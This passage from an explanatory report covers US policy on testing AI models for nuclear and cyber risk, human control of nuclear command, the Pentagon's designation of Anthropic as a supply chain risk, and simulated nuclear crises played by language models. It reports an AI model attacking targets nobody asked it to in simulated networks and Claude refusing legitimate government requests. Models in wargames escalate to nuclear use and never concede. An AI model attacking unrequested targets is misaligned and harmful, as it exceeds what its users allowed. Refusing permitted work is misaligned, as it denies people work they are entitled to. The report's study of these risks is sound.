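But the memorandum gave orders only to agencies, not companies. The 30 days began only when someone made a model available to the NNSA, so they never began if a developer withheld its model. Open-weight models were the exception, because anyone, including the government, could download their weights.

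The AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, had no part in assessing nuclear risks. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the memorandum left that work to the Energy Department. This probably helps explain why CAISI's published list of priorities omits nuclear weapons.

The institute did, however, coordinate the work through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it set up on 20 November 2024 to carry out the memorandum's plan for agencies to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to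 develop test methods and conduct red-teaming together in areas including nuclear and radiological security. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

TRAINS lets nuclear specialists help test a model even if its developer has no partnership with the NNSA. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which largely prevents refusals from hiding what a model knows. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that month, but NIST did not say how many dealt with nuclear risks.

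A month later, on 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it and its associated guidance, so Biden's instructions to the Energy Department no longer stand. The public text of the new memorandum contains no order to test models for nuclear risk, no 30-day deadline and no yearly report on the subject. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) complained that the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. Neither complaint is about testing models for nuclear risk, so that order may have been dropped only because the whole memorandum was rescinded.

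The NNSA may well still be testing what models know about nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum does not change the agencies' statutory powers, and the Atomic Energy Act still protects Restricted Data. The memorandum also directs the Energy Department and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI from theft and copying, and these may include joint red-team exercises. A classified annex was due by 3 September, and it could contain a new order on testing models' nuclear knowledge. On the public record, though, the Energy Department is now allowed to offer these tests but no longer required to.

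Outsiders have little chance of checking the results. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic said it would share its approach, runs an *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publishes material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, because the material might inform or attract the wrong people. Developers can write in system cards, the reports they publish about new models, that government scientists found no serious nuclear risk, but they cannot print the classified questions and answers that would let readers judge.

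### Is knowledge really the obstacle?

One objection to this work is that would-be bomb makers lack material far more than knowledge. The original science is 80 years old, according to the article extracted by Briefly, and North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot's help. A chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium or plutonium, however good its instructions. On this view, the NNSA's scientists would do more good guarding stockpiles.

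This objection is strong when the user is an amateur working alone, but weaker when the user is a government that already has material or is trying to produce it. A model that answers follow-up questions could save such a government more time than the Progressive article would have. A group could also steal enough uranium, and its lack of expertise would then be one of the few obstacles left.

AI may also change what counts as public knowledge. Biden's memorandum told agencies to reconsider how they declassify documents because AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. A model might combine harmless facts from thousands of old reports into information that officials meant to keep secret. The objection also hardly applies to radiological risks, since a device that only scatters radioactive material needs no enriched uranium or plutonium.

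The objection counts against relying on the classifier, but it does not show that testing is pointless. A company can watch only its own customers, and most of those who might ask about bombs are far from having the material. A government with a weapons programme has its own physicists and can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American company sees the questions. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because neither the developer nor the NNSA can get the weights back once people have downloaded them.

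## What part may AI play in nuclear forces and weapons work?

The nine nuclear-armed states also have to decide how much of the work of detecting an attack, ordering a strike and maintaining warheads to hand to software. American officials have said for years that no machine will decide to launch, but they have been vaguer about machines that help the president judge whether an attack is under way.

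### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, equipment and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and respond. In the United States, it works as a chain of five links. Many details are secret, so the table shows only what public statements and policy suggest about AI's role.

| Link | What happens | AI's place |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Computers have long sorted these signals, and machine learning could extend this |
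| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and brief the president | Planned as an aid for combining and summarising data |
| Decision | The president alone can order a nuclear strike | Excluded as decision-maker, but could help prepare options and targets |
| Order | Officers send a coded message, and crews check that it is genuine | Could help protect the networks, but not authorise a strike |
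| Execution | Crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order | Excluded from starting a launch |

General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command in charge of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help his staff handle information faster but that humans would always make the decisions. Speed matters because a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. The president might have under ten minutes to decide. The best argument for using AI in warning and assessment is that any time it saves would give the president more time to think.

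A state might also automate its forces to make its threats more believable. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, although officers in a bunker still had to act. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. An enemy cannot persuade such a system not to retaliate, but its owner may also be unable to stop it after a false alarm.

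### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to assessment as well as launch. But the review is a policy document, so a later president can drop it without Congress's approval.

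In October 2024 the Biden administration made the promise a rule for agencies. A framework issued alongside its national security memorandum on AI forbade using AI to remove the human from these nuclear tasks. The framework appears to have lapsed when President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The change weakens the rule, though it doesn't suggest that the Trump administration wants AI to launch missiles.

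Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a narrower promise when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision but not the assessment that leads to it. It is a political statement with no means of checking compliance. Checking would be hard because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot easily see what software a command post runs.

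Congress has come closer to making such promises law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, one of the yearly acts that set military policy, states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions checking commands and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". A policy statement in a statute is harder to discard than a posture review, but this one sets no penalty. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress used the fiscal 2026 act to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials are to write AI policy.

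On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill for fiscal 2027 that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The draft does not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

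The House version of the ban is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version was law by mid-November. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, and a motion to take it up failed on 14 July, with 50 senators for and 46 against (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. The dispute is about Iran and money. The nuclear clause itself seems to have little organised opposition, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

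Most other governments want an international rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China must have abstained.

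The American, British and French votes look odd because the three governments had jointly promised in 2022 to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. They probably object less to the principle than to letting other states set rules for their most secret systems. A broader resolution on military AI met less opposition, passing in committee by 166 votes to 5, compared with 115 to 8 for the nuclear one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but supporters can bring the subject back every year.

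### Why human approval may not be control

Suppose a program reports 200 incoming missiles with 98% confidence, and the president has six minutes to respond. He gives the order himself, so the United States has kept every promise that a human will make the decision. But he has no time to examine the data, and his advisers may know only what the same program reported, so the program has in effect made the most important judgement.

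People also tend to trust machines too much, even when they have time to check, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out problems, the students using it missed more of them than the students working without it. Some also followed the aid's advice when instruments they could see showed that it was wrong.

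The best-known case of an officer who rejected a computer's warning dates from September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and knew that the system was new. Sunlight on clouds had in fact triggered the alarm. Petrov's judgment was a useful check because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer.

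Invented numbers can show how much this independence matters. If a warning system raises ten serious false alarms over its lifetime and the officers catch nine, one reaches the president as a real attack. If automation bias means they catch only five, five reach the president. To bring that back to one, engineers would have to cut the software's false alarms from ten to two. Such reliability is hard to prove because a full-scale missile attack has never happened, so there are no recordings of one on which to train or test a program.

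AI could make warnings of nuclear attack more or less reliable, depending on how it is used. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. An AI program used as a third check might catch errors that tired officers miss. But if one program merges the two feeds before an officer sees them, a single software error could look like confirmation from both.

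The Senate draft addresses part of this problem. Liang reports that, for autonomous weapons and military AI generally, it would require monitoring data for the people in charge, a means of intervention, and a record of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills, because an officer who never assesses raw data will eventually lose the ability to do so. The draft leaves much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

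### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot watch an AI model advise a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they have built games instead. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models, all now obsolete, run eight fictional countries. The models tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

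Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

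The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only that model was told that the more extreme action was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom worked as intended, since opponents stepped back after only 25% of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases began with lesser steps by GPT-5.2 that accidents then made worse. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text.)

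Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne suggests that its training had set a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. With so few games, a win-loss split at least this lopsided would happen about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so something else in them may have affected the model.

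The scoring makes the rate of nuclear use hard to interpret. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model could therefore do well by escalating, and it had no cities or population to lose. People might have escalated too under these rules, but Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. He cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found earlier models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

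These games are poor evidence about whether AI would start a nuclear war through a real command system. As Payne notes, nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, and software that sorts radar signals is very different from a chatbot playing a president. The games are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a chatbot for options during a crisis. A tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it safely restrained, and real nuclear crises have very short deadlines. Any model that advises commanders should at least be tested under time pressure, and retested after each update.

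### Commercial models in the weapons laboratories

The laboratories that design and maintain American warheads already use commercial AI. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. With Microsoft, it would also install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year, and by 28 August the machine was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists at the two other NNSA weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

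Public descriptions of the work are too broad to show whether the model may help design a warhead. Los Alamos refers to national security research, while OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* emphasises reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so its scientists depend on simulations to judge whether ageing weapons still work. A language model could help them write simulation code or search decades of reports without having any role in launch decisions. A mistake in that code could still mislead them about a warhead, so they would need to check it as they check each other's code.

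OpenAI set some conditions on nuclear security work, promising "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Weapons scientists have used commercial equipment since the Manhattan Project, when physicists ran calculations on IBM machines, but it is unusual for a supplier to review how its product is used. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in early 2026 over whether a company has the right to set such limits.

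It is less clear who controls the weights, because the detailed terms are not public. The model runs on the laboratory's own computer and a classified network, so the government presumably has physical control of that copy. OpenAI may still own it and restrict its use by contract, but it probably cannot monitor questions there as it does on its public service, or switch the model off remotely. OpenAI's researchers with security clearances can advise on the projects they are shown, but the company has to trust the laboratory with the rest.

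Further training would strengthen the government's control over the model. If scientists trained a copy on secret warhead data, the new weights could contain Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not lawfully take them back to its ordinary offices. OpenAI would still have influence over upgrades, because its newer models have long since overtaken o3 and the laboratory needs the company's agreement to install them.

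## Who decides how the military may use a company's model?

OpenAI's conditions on nuclear security work caused no public dispute, but Anthropic's conditions on military use of its Claude models did. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's response, with opposite results.

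### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements of the same size.

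National security users had their own version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always forbidden the two uses that caused the dispute. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms, because it could not see what officials typed, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

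In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

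Anthropic refused to allow Claude in autonomous weapons because it thought the model too unreliable for a task where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that existing law had not anticipated AI. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records of a person's purchases and movements that no analyst would have time to connect, but a model could connect them for millions of people. The Pentagon insisted on a right to both uses. Yet in February a spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported.

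The Pentagon had practical grievances too. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. An Anthropic executive also asked a software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports that identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

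On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of certain contracts, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

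Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue, because defence contractors and other customers might drop Claude as well.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons clause it published applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to those rules as they then stood, even if officials later relaxed them. After criticism,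 it said in early March that the two sides had added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check how these clauses fit together.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei, not a neutral judge, told his employees that this safety layer was "safety theater". But OpenAI at least had software that could block a request, while Anthropic had relied on a written promise that it could not enforce.

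### The two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), defines risk more broadly, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

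| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage the product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from its national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
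| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Under either law, the Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went far beyond these limits, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it.

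### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and, in August, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

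The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it could not reach an installed model, the government stopped defending this claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it, and many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. In her view, section 3252 is about covert sabotage, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

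She also found serious faults in the procedure. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. It could let its contracts end and buy from a competitor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

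### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Anthropic had to bring its FASCSA challenge in the D.C. Circuit, where that law requires such cases to be filed (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

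The same three judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic argued that Congress used "manipulate" in a sinister sense, since the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that a company that trains its model to refuse tasks is manipulating how the model works, whatever its motive. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

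The judges asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, and on the disagreement about the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. The Pentagon had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, but the majority held the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds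 Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to keep out saboteurs, such as foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

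The evidence of refusals was thin. It came mainly from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also objects that the court gave weight to problems Anthropic had since resolved. But the episode shows that a model's training can block legitimate government work, and Katsas had reason to worry about that, although the usual remedy is to test the model and correct it.

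A more serious problem is that his reading of "manipulate" would cover nearly every AI supplier, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety layer gives it more power over the Pentagon's daily use than Anthropic ever had, so a future Secretary who fell out with OpenAI could use the same argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic's lawyers complain that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

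The two rulings can both be right about the law, because they interpret differently worded statutes. They are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. In California, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret tampering regardless of its contractual rights, which would mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the Pentagon's action by signing. Katsas held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to sign. If he is right, Lin had good grounds to doubt that anyone at the Pentagon feared sabotage. The rulings may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, where the wish to punish was plainest.

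### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not seem to have ruled by 2 December. The FASCSA designation therefore stands, and contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures remains in force, so a contractor may still use Claude in work for private customers.

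Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. That ruling may also help Anthropic, since it would be odd to give less protection to an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

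### Agencies that went on using Anthropic's models

Many agencies obeyed Trump's order at once. The NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on detecting dangerous nuclear questions, issued stop-work orders to the company and told its own teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Lin suspended the order a few weeks later.

By April, the NSA and NASA had begun using the flaw-finding model Claude Mythos, according to press reports that Lin cites. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. The FASCSA designation still applied to the whole Pentagon, including the NSA. The Pentagon had also used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), although the six-month phase-out permitted some such use.

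An agency that expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would not have brought in the company's newest and most powerful model. The NSA's continued use of Mythos strongly supports Lin's view that nobody seriously feared sabotage. It is weaker evidence against the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because an analyst who asks Mythos to look for flaws can try again if it refuses, while a missile defence crew has no time to. The Pentagon could reasonably have kept Claude out of weapons and used it everywhere else. But Hegseth's designation covered every Anthropic product on every Pentagon system, and the NSA's use of Mythos suggests that such a broad ban was unnecessary.

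Michael was still defending the label on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, and that the companies in its supply chain develop weapons. His complaint covered more than the two uses over which the talks had failed, and it conflicts with RedState's report that Anthropic allowed weapons development.

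### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, chiefly to give military orders priority. A president can require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. Another part of the act lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs.

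The act would easily cover an order for a model that Anthropic already sells. If computing capacity ran short, the Pentagon could get service before other customers.

The government's power to order the same model without its usage limits is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon would probably reply that the rule is about prices and payment. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so such an order would do little more than release officials from their promise to follow the limits.

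Ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its refusals would stretch the Defense Production Act furthest. Rules under the act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a model without safeguards. However, the statute's test is whether a company is capable of filling the order. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors, a car maker, to produce ventilators, although the company was already preparing to do so. Claude Gov would also weaken Anthropic's case, because it shows the company already adapts models for the government.

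Anthropic would have two good arguments against a demand to retrain its model. The first is that Congress would probably have to grant such a power clearly, as with the licensing of models, and a law about the order in which factories fill contracts doesn't mention changing a product's behaviour. The second is that forced retraining would compel the company to express values it rejects, though courts may not treat model weights as speech. The president could probably get the existing model, and might get it with external filters switched off, but a demand for retraining would probably fail. No court has yet ruled on any of these questions.

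Hegseth would also have trouble getting good work from unwilling engineers, who could resign because the act does not cover employment contracts. If the Pentagon feared hidden tampering, it would be foolish to order the people it distrusted to build it a new model. Lin saw a related contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, but forcing it to retrain its model would increase the danger.

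### The government's policy and the supplier's refusal

The Pentagon's best argument is that a company that can decide which lawful operations its product may support has a say in military policy without answering to the public. Voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

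This is a strong argument for buying from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed within days. But if the Pentagon could easily replace Claude, Anthropic had no veto over military policy, and the Pentagon did not need to threaten the company's other business. The case for threatening a company would be stronger if only that company made a model good enough for an urgent task, or if all the leading developers refused the same use.

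Allowing only "lawful" uses also restricts the military less than it seems to. No statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. A supplier who agrees to any lawful use today may therefore be agreeing to uses that the Pentagon's own rules still forbid.

Anthropic has a stronger case for limiting Claude's use in weapons than in surveillance. It trained Claude and knows how the model fails, so its opinion that Claude is not ready to choose targets deserves weight, as an aircraft maker's warning about a safe speed would. A general may still decide to take the risk but should not expect Anthropic to endorse it. How much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question, on which Anthropic's engineers have no special expertise. The company may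 refuse to take part, as any business may, but its refusal protects nobody if an agency buys another model. Only Congress could set a limit on surveillance that binds every agency and supplier.

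## How do agencies test models that can attack computer systems?

Testers can find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, but they cannot test nuclear weapons skills this way. They set up a practice network on isolated computers, give the model ordinary tools and a target, and watch how far it gets. They don't need a secret answer key because they can see whether the model reached the protected file. In shorter exercises, the model must find a flaw in one program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In longer ones, it must get through a simulated company network, where each step depends on the ones before it.

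### What Mythos and Astra could do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Claude Mythos Preview both kinds of exercise in April 2026. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve until a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. With earlier models, a skilled person would have had to take over partway through. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

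Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 30% and the institute had stopped after four attempts, it would have had about a one in four chance of seeing no successes. An agency that stops testing too soon can therefore clear a dangerous model. The exercise was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

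On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on the company's own scale. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. In the 2025 version of the scale, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

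The British institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and reported on 28 September that the model sometimes attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Astra completed such an attack, through a software supplier, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of skill alone would miss this tendency, because a model that attacks only the targets it is given could get the same score on a hacking benchmark as one that attacks others too.

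### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June, President Trump signed the US response to Mythos, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) until 1 August to produce a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

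A model that passes the benchmark's threshold is a covered frontier model. The order gives the decision to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Director of CISA. It is unclear what the NSA Director decides, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold or to the verdict on a particular model. Most readers, including the lawyers at Ropes & Gray, think the NSA Director makes the final decision on each model. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never see how its own model scored.

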